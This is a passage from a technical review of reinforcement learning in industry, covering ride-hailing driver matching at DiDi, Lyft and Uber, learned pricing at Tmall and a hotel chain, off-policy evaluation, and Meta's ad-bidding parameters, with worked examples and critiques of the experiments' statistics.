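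Even the smaller figures are uncertain. A 30-day test begins with stock that the old system ordered, so a policy that simply buys less will lower inventory at once but cause stockouts only later. Matching can also reintroduce regression to the mean, because some control products will have resembled the treated ones only during an unusual month, and their return to normal shifts the comparison in one direction or the other. The control group's holding cost rose by 22% in a year with no change of policy, so it is risky to read much into Alibaba's 20% fall from one summer to the next.

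Zhao and colleagues also used data from a major promotion to test how much reinforcement learning contributed. The network that had only imitated the reference answers cut total cost by 10.0% compared with JD.com's existing system. Reinforcement learning guided by the same answers did not improve on this, with a saving of 9.9%, because those answers suit ordinary weeks and were too cautious for a promotion. Further training on a small set of decisions by human experts raised the saving to 11.2%.

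## DiDi and Lyft: learned values inside a driver-matching system

DiDi and Lyft use reinforcement learning to estimate the value of moving a driver from one place to another, and a conventional algorithm to match drivers with riders. Ride-hailing decisions are harder to separate than inventory decisions at Amazon and Alibaba, which can set most orders one product at a time because an order for kettles rarely changes the demand for toasters. A driver who takes one rider is unavailable to all the others and ends the trip in a different part of the city.

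### Why the nearest driver can be the wrong choice

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. Rider 1 requests a car at 6:00. Driver A is three minutes away and Driver B is two, so the nearest-driver rule sends B. A minute later, a request comes from Rider 2, who is five minutes from B but ten from A. The pickups take 12 minutes in total, but would have taken 8 if Lyft had sent A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2. Companies therefore collect requests and match them in batches. Lyft's batches last only a few seconds, since riders don't like to wait for a match.

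Batching doesn't account for where drivers will be needed next. Suppose one driver is at a station where a train is due, another is a little further away in a quiet suburb, and a rider near the station wants to go to the outskirts. Sending the station driver saves a kilometer of driving but leaves the station without a car when the train arrives. Drivers must then come from far away. Longer pickups leave fewer drivers free, which makes the next pickups even longer. Economists call this spiral the wild goose chase.

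### How the system divides the work

Ten drivers and ten riders can be paired in 3.6 million ways, too many for a program to learn a value for each. Researchers instead treat each driver as a separate agent and learn one value function that all drivers share. *RideGym* (2026) credits Xu and colleagues with first using this approach at scale in ride-hailing, in work at DiDi from 2018.

Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a later DiDi system. It keeps a value $V_s$ for each small area $s$, an estimate of what a driver there will go on to earn. When the system matches a driver in $s$ to a trip that ends in $s'$, it updates

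$$V_s\leftarrow V_s+\alpha\left[p\,(r+\gamma V_{s'})+(1-p)\,\gamma V_s-V_s\right].$$

Here $r$ is the fare, averaged with recent fares in the area so that a temporary discount has little effect. A separate model, trained on past trips, estimates $p$, the chance that the trip goes ahead. The formula includes $p$ because the update happens before anyone knows whether the driver or rider will cancel. A driver who stays idle earns nothing and stays in place, so the value of that area shrinks slightly. The value does not depend explicitly on the time of day, but it changes through the day as new trips come in.

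The system then gives each possible driver–rider pair a weight, known as the *edge weight*:

$$E=p\left[w_r\,r^*+w_v\,(\gamma V_{s'}-V_s)^*-w_f\,f^*\right].$$

The middle term is the gain or loss in value from moving the driver, and $f$ is a penalty such as the pickup distance. Asterisks mark quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so that the weights $w$ don't depend on currency or units. Every two seconds, the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of driver-rider pairs with the largest total weight, using each driver and each rider at most once. The system updates the values every ten seconds.

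In the station example, let the value be 40 at the station, 10 in the suburb and 20 at the rider's destination, with $\gamma=0.9$. The trip changes the station driver's value by $18-40=-22$ and the suburban driver's by $18-10=+8$. Suppose recent trips have changed value by −2 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. DiDi's rescaling formula then turns the two changes into 0.12 and 0.73. With weights of 0.5 on the fare, 0.5 on the value and 0.3 on distance, the calculation is:

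| | Station driver | Suburban driver |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup distance | 1 km | 2 km |
| Chance of completion | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fare, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change in value, rescaled | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Distance, rescaled | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Edge weight without the value term | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Edge weight with the value term | 0.21 | 0.37 |

The learned value makes the system send the suburban driver instead of the station driver, which leaves a car at the station. If the fare is 15 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update raises the suburb's value from 10 to about 11.8.

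Harsha and colleagues used a similar approach for shipments, combining a learned estimate of the future with an exact search for the best decision. In driver matching, the assignment algorithm guarantees that no driver gets two riders at once, so the program doesn't have to learn that rule. Wrong learned values can still produce poor matches, but the fare and distance also count. DiDi can change the weights on these factors during the day. In simulations of one city, the best weight on the fare fell from 0.43 at the start of the day to 0.008 at the end, because the learned values start at zero and become useful only after enough trips.

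### Why DiDi alternated policies

Randomizing by rider would have the same flaw as randomizing products that share a warehouse, because both groups would draw on the same drivers. Suppose there are ten drivers and twelve riders, six on the new system and six on the old, and the new system only gives its own riders priority. All six of them would get a driver, leaving four drivers for the other group. The test would show 50% more completed trips on the new system, though the total would still be ten. The test can also understate the gain, because if the new system keeps a driver at the station, a rider in the old group may get that car.

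DiDi therefore ran a two-week switchback experiment in five cities, alternating every three hours between a limited version of the system and its existing method, which did not account for future effects.

| City | Requests | Driver income | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4,456,166 | +1.977% | +0.260% |
| II | 6,075,712 | +1.255% | +0.680% |
| IV | 1,036,612 | +0.279% | +0.453% |
| V | 469,739 | −0.739% | −0.822% |
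| VI | 189,366 | +0.145% | −1.102% |
| Weighted average | | +1.342% | +0.422% |

The average weights each city by its requests, and Cities I and II account for 86% of them. If each city counted equally, the average rise in driver income would be 0.58%. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues give no margins of error, so the loss in City V may be noise. Wen, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* that ride-hailing tests seldom last more than two weeks and typically look for effects of 0.5% to 2%, which makes it very hard to tell which policy is better.

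The gains were larger in simulation than in live tests. In City I, simulated driver income rose 4.28% and the completion rate rose 3.57%, about two and fourteen times the live gains, respectively. In City II, the simulated income gain of 1.36% was close to the live 1.255%. The comparison isn't exact because the simulated baseline minimized pickup distance, while the live baseline was a business system with many constraints tuned to suit it.

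### How long each slot should last

DiDi's three-hour slots may be too short to separate the effects of the two policies. When DiDi switches back to the old policy, the drivers are still where the new one left them, so some of the new policy's effect is counted toward the old one. Lyft found that most of its metrics took two to three hours to settle after a switch, and concluded that it needed slots of more than four hours. If DiDi's metrics settle as slowly, much of each slot reflected a mixture of the two policies. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between policies usually underestimates long-term effects.

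Longer slots also have a drawback. Unusually high demand at noon, perhaps because of rain, tends to last for hours. If the policies alternate often, both run during the rain, but if each runs for a whole day, only one may. Wen and colleagues show that frequent switching gives more precise estimates when such disturbances persist and carryover is weak, and that daily or otherwise infrequent switching works best when carryover is strong. A policy designed to move drivers to better places will tend to have strong carryover, because it works by changing where drivers are later.

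### The 5.3% estimate

In late December 2021 DiDi switched one large city entirely to the new system, which left no control periods there. The researchers compared it with 36 nearby cities that kept the old method, using *synthetic difference-in-differences*. This method weights the untreated cities so that their combined trend resembles the treated city's before the switch, then uses their combined later path to estimate what would have happened without the switch. The treated city ended up about 5.3% above that estimate.

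This figure is not comparable with the 1.342%. The outcome is an undisclosed mixture of performance measures, so it can't be read as a rise in driver income. It also comes from one treated city over a few weeks that included the New Year holiday, so a local event or another change DiDi made there at the same time would look the same as an effect of the system. The researchers think part of the difference from the switchback result comes from long-term effects that the switchback test missed, and part may come from seasonal changes. They add that the system had not run long enough for a firm conclusion.

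### Lyft learns while it matches

Lyft began its project in early 2020, when the pandemic disrupted its demand and later left it short of drivers. Earlier systems typically learned values from a large set of past trips and then kept them fixed for a week or so. Lyft wanted values that followed the market, so its program updates them continuously from new requests, fares and matches. In Miami, the values rose above the previous week's level around New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and came back down a few days later.

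Lyft's value is the average amount that a driver at a given place and time goes on to earn. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. earns \$300 before logging off and another earns \$150, the value is \$225. The weight of a match is

$$r+(1-c)\left(\gamma^{d}V_{s'}-V_s\right),$$

where $r$ is the expected fare, $c$ the chance of cancellation and $d$ the length of the trip. A long trip delays the driver's later earnings, so the discount is larger. A table with an entry for every place and time would have too little data in most cells, so Lyft adds up contributions from overlapping map squares, time periods and vehicle types. The team decided against a neural network because it would be too hard to inspect in such a critical system.

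In 2021 Lyft tested the system for about a month in all its regions. In a simplified version of the design, Lyft randomly picks one of the two policies for Monday morning, uses the other on Monday evening, and reverses the order a week later, so each policy gets one Monday morning and one Monday evening in every region. Lyft discarded data from just before and after each switch.

| Measure | Change |
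|---|---|
| Requests with no available driver | −13% |
| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Trips with a five-star rating | +1% |
| Revenue | over \$30 million a year |

The 13% is relative, so if 5% of requests had found no driver before, 4.35% would afterwards. The paper doesn't give the starting rate or any margins of error, and the revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models. One of the researchers told Kellogg Insight (2023) that the number of Lyft users hadn't grown and that the gain came from better use of drivers. Lyft adopted the system everywhere in late 2021.

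### Newer systems at Uber and DiDi

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* described a similar system in July 2025. A neural network estimates driver values, and Uber retrains it weekly. The training data include idle periods with zero reward, because a network trained only on completed trips would not learn which destinations leave drivers without work. If the estimates become less accurate, the matching system automatically gives them less influence. In worldwide switchback tests, driver earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%. Uber uses the values in more than 400 cities and also uses them to position autonomous vehicles.

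DiDi has since replaced its 2022 method. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with DiDi's current production system in simulations of three cities. The older method had a completion rate 0.48% to 0.71% lower and slightly longer pickups. GenMatch replaces both the value formula and the assignment algorithm with one neural network, which picks pairs one at a time and reconsiders the rest after each choice. It learns by imitating matches that led to completed trips, so it is no longer reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In a 14-day test in three cities with hourly switching, driver income rose by 2.99%. In the one city with both simulated and live results, the total value of trips rose by 0.55% in simulation and 4.89% in live use, whereas gains usually shrink outside simulation.

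### What the objective leaves out

**Waiting time.** DiDi's 2022 system counts pickup distance only as a penalty, and the tuned weight on it was at most 0.004 in City I, compared with 0.22 to 0.55 in City II. Neither DiDi's 2022 test nor Lyft's results table includes waiting times, although Azagirre and colleagues write that waits became shorter. Liu and colleagues measured pickup time and found that the 2022 method lengthened it by 0.22% to 0.42%, at most 1.5 seconds on a six-minute pickup, while GenMatch shortened it by 1.84%. Waits can still be long in particular districts without this showing in the average. The value term lowers the weight of a trip to a quiet area, so riders going there may wait longer when drivers are scarce.

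The reward also has to set how much a minute of waiting matters compared with a canceled trip. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALIGN-HOLD* that hand-written rewards scale poorly because preferences differ between regions and times. Their system decides how long DiDi should hold back a possible match in the hope of a better one. It learns its reward by comparing completed trips with failed attempts for the same request, the same driver or the same moment. In a 28-day test in five Brazilian cities, completed trips rose by 0.57% and driver income by 0.64%, while the time to acceptance did not change significantly. But the labels record only whether a trip was completed, so a long wait that the rider tolerates doesn't count against a match.

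**The spread of income.** Maximizing total income does not distinguish between two drivers earning \$100 each and one earning \$200 while the other earns nothing. DiDi, Lyft and Uber do not report how evenly income is spread among drivers. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, simulated cities with different layouts and numbers of taxis, and found that the choice of matching algorithm can create inequality among drivers. Learned values might reduce it, because subtracting $V_s$ favors drivers in quiet areas, as in the station example, but none of the companies has tested this.

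In *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021) added fairness among drivers to the objective of a system for shared rides. The system served more riders than the best existing methods, both overall and in the worst-off neighborhood. They also tested a scheme in which drivers keep a fraction of their income and pay the rest into a common pool. For some fractions, most drivers earned close to their *Shapley value*, a measure of how much each driver adds to the total, and still had a reason to work hard.

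**Small cities.** Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that considering only the present when matching already works well where drivers and requests are sparse. Another possible reason is that fewer trips give the program less to learn from. Lyft tested its smaller, sparser regions separately and reports gains there too, but its results table doesn't show them on their own. In the GenMatch test, the completion rate was 4.51% higher in the smallest city, with about 1,730 completed trips a day, and 3.26% higher in the largest, with about 13,800. Small size therefore doesn't rule out a gain. But in 2022 a DiDi manager who looked only at the weighted average gain of 1.342% might have launched the system in City V, where driver income had fallen.

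## Learned prices at Tmall and in a hotel chain

Past sales records don't directly show what new prices would have earned, so a retailer has to charge those prices to real customers or estimate their effect from the records. Alibaba did both on Tmall, years before it began using a single network to order stock there. In *Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe field experiments that began in July 2018. They knew of no earlier use of deep reinforcement learning to set real prices.

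### How the Tmall program chose prices

The program set one price per product per day. The researchers avoided faster changes because a price's effect takes time to show, and because frequent changes could damage a product's reputation. The state covered the product's prices, discounts, sales, visitors and competition. Prices had to stay between the product's recent lowest and highest prices. The researchers tried DQN, which chose among price bands, and DDPG, which set an exact price.

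Visitor numbers on Tmall vary so much that they hide the effect of price on revenue, so the researchers used revenue per visitor, $x_t$, as the reward. This worked for luxury goods, where price and revenue per visitor had a correlation of −0.57 over 90 days. For everyday goods the correlation was only 0.15 and training might never have converged, so the researchers instead rewarded the change in revenue per visitor from an earlier day, $r_t=x_t-x_{t-\tau}$.

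If selling never ends, this doesn't alter which policy is best. Take $\tau=1$ and let $S=x_0+\gamma x_1+\gamma^2x_2+\dots$ be the discounted total of revenue per visitor. The discounted total of the changes is

$$S-(x_{-1}+\gamma S)=(1-\gamma)S-x_{-1}.$$

The last term is already fixed when the policy starts, so a policy that maximizes one total also maximizes the other. Training on changes helps the policy learn, probably because subtracting yesterday's figure removes lasting differences between products. In offline tests, the policy trained on changes performed better and more steadily.

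Dividing by visitors has a drawback, because a low price can attract more visitors. Suppose 100 people visit and spend 1.00 each on average. If a price cut raises the number of visitors to 200 and lowers average spending to 0.80, revenue rises by 60% but the reward falls.

Alibaba had no simulator of its customers, and an untrained program would have lost money on bad prices. The researchers therefore pretrained the networks on records of past prices set by specialists and older rules. Before going live, they checked each policy against records it hadn't trained on, averaging the reward only over cases where the recorded price was close to the policy's choice. For everyday goods, they used 60 days of records on over 40,000 products, training on 59 days and testing on the last. DDPG beat DQN once it had enough training records.

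This check can mislead. If managers cut prices on days when they expected a rush, the rush looks like an effect of the low price. A single test day also can't show how today's price affects next week's sales.

### Comparing similar products

Liu and colleagues write that showing different customers different prices at the same time is illegal, so they could not randomize customers. Instead, they compared the products priced by the program with *similar products*, which had the same brand and category and similar sales, and which managers continued to price. For everyday goods, they measured the change in revenue per visitor since the same day a year earlier, which removes seasonal effects. When both groups followed the same pricing policy for 30 days, their scores were 1.00 and 0.99.

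A company that can't charge customers different prices can still run pricing experiments by randomizing products instead of customers. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, does this, so every customer in a country sees the same price for a given shoe. On Tmall, the researchers randomized only when they divided products between DQN and DDPG.

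Products matched on brand and category are also the ones customers are most likely to switch between. If a learned price draws ten buyers from a matched shampoo, the difference in sales between the groups grows by twenty, but Alibaba sells no more shampoo than before.

The first experiment was a clearance sale. DQN set discounts from 10% to 90% on 500 luxury products, mainly handbags and clothes, with about ten units of each in stock. Managers priced 2,000 similar products. Both groups kept their ordinary prices for 15 days, and then the sale ran for the next 15.

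| Daily average | DQN | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor before the sale | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Revenue per visitor during the sale | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Profit per visitor before the sale | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Profit per visitor during the sale | 0.16 | −0.04 |

Liu and colleagues rescaled the figures so that the managers' products had a revenue of 1 and a profit of −1 per visitor on the opening day. The managers' profit averaged −0.04 over the fifteen days, which adds up to −0.6, so they made 0.4 over the other fourteen days and their overall loss came entirely from selling below cost on the first. DQN also sold at a loss on one day late in the sale, and revenue and profit were higher on the days that followed. The paper doesn't report how much stock each group had left, which matters in a clearance sale because a policy that keeps prices high can earn more per visitor while leaving goods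 unsold.

The second experiment covered everyday goods with practically unlimited stock. Over 30 days, 1,000 products priced by DQN scored 5.10 on the year-on-year measure, compared with 1.00 for 3,000 similar products priced by managers. In the next 30 days, DDPG scored 6.07 and DQN 5.03.

These scores compare growth in revenue per visitor with growth under the managers, so a score of 5 does not mean that revenue rose fivefold. If revenue per visitor had grown by 1% in a year under the managers, a score of 5 would mean growth of roughly 5%. The paper doesn't give the underlying growth, so readers can't convert the scores into money. The managers were also a weak baseline for these goods, because they had too many products to price by hand. They usually set a price at the start of the month and changed it only if revenue fell short. The test also could not show how rival sellers would respond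 over time, including whether rivals' own pricing programs would learn to keep prices high.

### One discount for a whole hotel

A hotel sells the same rooms through several channels, such as direct booking, membership and online travel agencies, each with its own discount. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning approach for hotel revenue management*, tested reinforcement learning for dividing rooms among these channels at China Lodging Group, a budget chain with about 2,000 hotels. The company had found it impractical to estimate demand and cancellations, and its managers would not follow an allocation they couldn't explain. The algorithm therefore chose only the average discount, a number that managers already used, according to Rawat.

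The program divides the 90 days before a night's stay into ten periods, each with about a tenth of the bookings. The state is the current period and the average revenue per room sold so far, rounded to one of eleven levels. The action is an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%. The policy therefore comes from a table of $10\times 11\times 3=330$ values, which managers can read. Each value is the average revenue that past nights earned after the same discount in the same state. One time in ten, the program tries a random discount at most one step from the best known one.

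The small table matters because hotels generate little data. From March to June, one hotel has about 120 nights, which give about 1,200 observations, or fewer than four per table entry. The program started from values estimated on the previous three months of bookings. DQN, by comparison, failed completely on Rawat's two-stage supply chain after 500 periods of experience.

A *linear program*, which finds the best value of a weighted sum under linear constraints, then divides the rooms:

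$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_k w_kx_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_kx_k=C,\qquad \sum_k\delta_kx_k\le d\,C.$$

Here $C$ is the number of rooms left, $x_k$ the number offered to channel $k$, $\delta_k$ that channel's discount, $w_k$ the hotel's preference for the channel, and $d$ the learned average discount. Suppose 20 rooms are left. Direct bookings get 10% off and have a weight of 1, while agency bookings get 30% off and have a weight of 2. With a learned average discount of 20%, the program offers ten rooms to each channel. At 15%, it offers fifteen to direct customers and five to agencies.

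### What five hotels can show

The company tested the system from March to June 2015 in five Shanghai hotels, drawn at random from ten candidates. The random draw avoids the problem with Alibaba's inventory pilot, where managers chose products that were doing badly. Chen and colleagues used *synthetic control*, much as DiDi did with cities, comparing each test hotel with a weighted average of untreated hotels from a pool of 271 others in Shanghai.

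| Measure | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per available room | +11.80% | 0.009 |
| Average room rate | +5.93% | 0.116 |
| Occupancy | +5.15% | 0.136 |

Revenue per available room is the room rate multiplied by the share of rooms occupied. The p-values come from a permutation test, which measures how often a gap as large would appear by chance. Revenue quite clearly rose in these hotels, but it is less clear whether higher rates or fuller hotels were responsible. One hotel gained mainly through occupancy and another mainly through its room rate.

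A small p-value is weak evidence of how much the chain's other hotels would gain. If the true gain varies between hotels with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the average of five hotels has a standard error of 3.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval around 11.8% runs from about 2% to 22%. Either gain would be worth having, but a 22% gain would justify much more spending than a 2% gain. The pilot also covered only one brand in one city for one season. If some of the five hotels' extra guests came from a sister hotel nearby, the chain as a whole gained less than those hotels did. China Lodging Group still adopted the system after the trial.

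More records of ordinary price changes might not have settled the matter. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* reports that difference-in-differences estimates of the response to price are too inaccurate for hotel rooms, because purchases are infrequent and demand varies by room type, location and season. The method suits uniform products that people buy often and in large quantities.

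### Estimating a new policy from old records

Companies would rather know what a pricing policy will earn before they charge anyone the new prices. The basic method of off-policy evaluation, *importance weighting*, estimates this from an older policy's log by counting a recorded case more heavily if the new policy would have made the same choice more often. If the log holds $n$ sequences of decisions, the estimate is

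$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_t\frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)G_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the probability that the old policy gave to the recorded action, $\pi$ the probability that the new policy would give it, and $G_i$ the total reward in sequence $i$.

Start with sequences of one step. An old policy offered a discount to 20% of customers and the full price to 80%. In a log of ten customers, the two with a discount brought an average profit of 3, and the eight without one brought 2, so the log averages 2.2. The new policy would give 60% of customers a discount. The weights are $0.6/0.2=3$ for a discount and $0.4/0.8=0.5$ for the full price, and the estimate is

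$$\frac{2\times3\times3+8\times0.5\times2}{10}=2.6.$$

The method estimates what the new policy would earn if customers kept behaving as they did in the log. It needs the probability with which the old policy chose each price, which human price managers don't record. That is one reason the Tmall researchers could only match recorded prices to similar ones.

The weights become hard to use over longer sequences because they multiply. Suppose the old policy picked one of six discounts at random for each of 40 customers, and the new one picks its favorite discount 75% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The weight is multiplied by 4.5 for each customer who got the favorite discount and by 0.3 for each customer who got another. A typical sequence ends up with a weight of about one ten-trillionth, and a few rare sequences with much larger weights determine almost all of the estimate.

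### Random discounts and missing situations

Rawat tested how well such methods work in a simulated market, where he could calculate the optimal discounts. A shop offers each of 40 customers in turn a discount between zero and 25% on a product that costs the shop 0.30 and has a full price of 1. Customers compare the offer with the average discount so far. A discount below that average deters them 1.5 times as strongly as a discount equally far above it attracts them.

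The task was to rank six policies from logged data alone:

- no discount
- a steady 5%
- a steady 10%
- the discount with the highest immediate profit
- random discounts
- a policy learned offline by conservative Q-learning, which is pessimistic about actions that are rare in the log

Rawat used three logs of 500 sequences each. The shop chose discounts at random in the first log and mostly followed the highest-immediate-profit rule in the second, while the third log mixed seven past policies. The table shows the average rank correlation between estimated and true values over ten repetitions, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

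| Log | Learned value function | Importance weighting | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | −0.04 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| One past policy | −0.33 | −0.65 | −0.17 |
| Several past policies | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

Random discounts fill the log with equal numbers of every discount, which is why an experimenter would normally choose them, but they also keep the average discount close to 12.5%. After 40 customers it usually lies within about 1.4 points of that figure, and ten customers in a row would all be offered the full price only once in about 60 million tries. Never discounting, the best of the six policies, keeps the average close to zero. Three-quarters of the situations it reached had a lower average discount than 99% of those in the random log. The log therefore had data on how customers responded when a shop that usually gave discounts charged the full price, but almost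 none on customers who were used to paying it. The learned value function had to extrapolate, and it undervalued the best policy.

The mixed log closed this gap because some past policies rarely gave discounts and others gave them constantly. The policy that the learned value function ranked highest then had a true value an average of 0.04 below that of the best policy, compared with 0.21 below with the random log. The true values of the six policies spanned a range of 0.34.

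Part of the improvement came from the setup, because four of the six candidates closely resembled policies in the mixture. The conservative Q-learning policy did not, and importance weighting gave it an effective sample size of only 1.5 from the mixed log's 500 sequences. The learned value function still estimated that policy's value to within 0.01. A company that wants to evaluate future prices this way should keep records of old pricing policies, and may learn more by holding different price levels for weeks than by shuffling them daily.

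### Field tests reported since 2025

Most recent live tests of learned prices involve systems that predict the result of a single decision and then optimize that decision, so they are not tests of reinforcement learning. Zalando's system forecasts daily sales of each product at each discount and recommends the discount that best balances long-term profit and current revenue. In 23 randomized tests across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024, Birr and colleagues found that profit rose by 6% compared with the old, partly manual method, with a confidence interval from 0.8% to 11.0%. Revenue did not change significantly. The tests lasted 4 to 10 days, and Zalando designed the random assignment to limit customers' switching between similar products in different groups.

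Birr and colleagues show in a simulation that a forecast can overstate the profit from the prices chosen with it. With one forecasting model, the optimizer predicted 115% of the profit possible with a perfect forecast but achieved 93%. An optimizer picks the discount with the highest predicted profit, so it tends to pick discounts for which the forecast is too optimistic.

Changing demand can also lead a pricing model to recommend the wrong price, a problem that *Learning Deployable Causal Action Geometry under Temporal Non-Stationarity* (2026) addresses for Taobao, Alibaba's largest marketplace. Suppose that in a busy month a shop charges a low price on nine days, earning 100 a day, and a high price on one day, earning 110. In a quiet month it charges the low price on one day, earning 50, and the high price on nine days, earning 60 a day. The high price earns 10 more per day in both months,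 but across all the days the low price averages 95 and the high price 65, so a model that pools the months wrongly recommends the low price.

The remedy is to compare prices within each period and assume only that the shape of the response carries over between periods, while the level and strength of demand may change. In a randomized test on Taobao, the system raised the value of sales by 1.16% and the number of purchases by 1.70%, so the average value of a purchase fell slightly.

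Airlines, like hotels, have few randomized tests. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-week pilot in which IBM and a global airline priced premium seats. The method estimates the chance of a purchase at each price, then builds a short decision tree that staff can read. Revenue from seat upgrades rose 6.9% per booking, measured by synthetic control. The airline projected \$50 million to \$150 million in extra revenue a year.

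Recent work does apply reinforcement learning to *assortment*, the choice of which products to show each customer when stock is limited. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Assortment Customization*, trained an actor-critic method in a simulator built from past transactions. It earned significantly more long-term revenue than some existing methods, but they tested it only in simulation.

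### Customers who remember discounts

Methods that optimize one decision at a time can misjudge discounts, because customers remember them. Suppose a product costs the shop 6 and sells for 10. Ten people buy it each day, for a profit of 40. At 20% off, 25 people buy it and the profit is 50. The next day the price returns to 10, but only six people buy because some customers now hope for another discount, and the profit is 24. Profit over the two days is 74, compared with 80 without the discount. A program rewarded only for the current day's profit would choose the discount.

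In Rawat's simulated market, the rule that maximized immediate profit came last of the six policies, just behind random discounts. Never discounting earned 9% more. A program can learn to avoid this loss only if its reward counts later days and its state includes past discounts. The Tmall program had a discount factor of 0.99 and used some price history, but neither Tmall experiment lasted long enough to show a slow change in what customers expect to pay.

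*Personalized Promotions in Practice* (Baek, Ma and Mitrofanov, 2025) gives direct evidence that customers remember. It reports on work with a large American home decor retailer that emails each customer a daily coupon for 10% to 20% off. The United States generally allows such personal discounts if they don't deceive customers or break discrimination or competition law, so the retailer could randomize customers, which Alibaba could not.

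The system predicts each customer's chance of buying with each coupon and sends the one with the highest expected revenue the next day, within a budget. In a 2024 test on 20 million customers, it raised revenue by 4.5% over 11 days compared with the retailer's old method, which grouped customers roughly by how long they had been with the shop and how much they spent. The new system gave small coupons to people who would probably have bought anyway and large ones to people who needed an incentive.

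The retailer drew a random coupon every day for each customer in a separate group of 150,000. When that day's coupon was small, people whose best coupon in the previous four days had been 15% or less were 30% more likely to buy than people who had seen a bigger one. When it was large, they were 17% more likely. If the comparison looked back seven days instead of four, the difference on a day with a small coupon was 137%, but this figure is very uncertain. Only one customer in 128 would draw seven small coupons in a row, and fewer than one in a thousand customers bought anything on a given day, so it is probably based on a few purchases.

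The deployed system uses this memory to predict that a customer who recently got a large coupon will respond less to another, so it tends to send a smaller one next. But it doesn't account for how today's large coupon will reduce sales later in the week. Baek and colleagues worked out the best long-run schedule for a customer who remembers the best discount of the last few days. With a three-day memory, one such schedule repeats 10% off for three days and 20% off on the fourth, so the customer has forgotten the last large coupon when the next one arrives.

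They note that Alibaba's livestream shopping service had already used deep reinforcement learning to set personal discounts to increase long-term revenue. Their retailer wanted a simpler model so managers could see why a customer received a better coupon.

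## Advertising bids at Meta and Alibaba

Advertisers can't weigh thousands of auctions a second by hand, so advertising platforms run automated bidders for them. The advertiser sets a budget, an end date and perhaps a target cost per sale, and a program bids for each *impression*, meaning one showing of an advertisement to one person. Each win uses up part of the budget, leaving less for later auctions.

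### One multiplier for every auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under standard assumptions, a bidder with a limited budget should bid the same multiple $m$ of every impression's predicted value, as Zhou, Loh and colleagues explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (2026). The bidder then wins an impression of value $v$ and price $p$ whenever $mv\ge p$, so it buys every impression that offers at least $1/m$ of value per dollar.

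Suppose an advertiser has \$4 and three impressions arrive in turn. The first is worth 6 and costs \$4, the second is worth 4 and costs \$1, and the third is worth 6 and costs \$3. If the program bids 1 times each impression's value, it spends the whole budget on the first and gets a value of 6. If it bids 0.6 times the value, its bids are \$3.60, \$2.40 and \$3.60, so it misses the first impression and wins the other two, for a value of 10.

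The right multiple depends on auctions that haven't happened yet, so many platforms adjust it as the campaign runs, using a feedback controller. A simple version is

$$m_t=m_{t-1}+K_p\,e_t+K_i\,(e_0+e_1+\dots+e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is the share of opportunities that have passed minus the share of the budget spent. If half the opportunities have passed and 60% of the money is gone, $e_t$ is −0.1. If the errors so far add up to −0.3, then with $K_p=0.5$ and $K_i=0.1$ the multiple falls from 1 to 0.92. Engineers choose the two constants, and one choice has to serve hundreds of thousands of different campaigns. This leaves some room for a learning program to do better.

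### Meta tunes its existing formula

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta used reinforcement learning to set advertising bids. Each campaign is one episode of up to a week. Every minute, the bidding program receives figures such as the share of the budget spent and the average past bid, and it sets one bid level for all auctions in that minute. The auction system scales this level by the predicted chance that each person will buy or take another action the advertiser wants. The reward is the value of the auctions won. With a discount factor of 0.9998, the program plans about 5,000 minutes ahead, or three and a half days.

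Meta already had a bidding formula with about two dozen adjustable parameters, and the researchers trained those parameters instead of replacing the formula. During training, the formula serves as the actor, and a small neural network adds random variation to its bids. A second network, the critic, estimates future value. Meta then discards both networks and deploys only the formula's new parameters, so advertisers deal with the same kind of rule as before. Because the critic is needed only during training, it can use information that the live formula doesn't receive.

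Meta collected data with its existing bidding formula instead of letting an untrained program bid with real money. Korenkevych and colleagues warn that at this scale even a slightly worse policy can lose millions of dollars within hours. Meta added random noise of about 5% to each of the formula's bids, so a \$1.00 bid usually came out between \$0.90 and \$1.10. The noise lowered performance by about 0.5%, close to the most the company would accept for two weeks on a fraction of its traffic. The log covered about 200,000 campaigns and 1.2 billion bidding decisions.

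That loss is small if the result is useful. If the noisy bids had affected 5% of traffic for two weeks, a gain of 0.17% on all traffic would have made up for the loss in about two days.

### Penalizing untested bids

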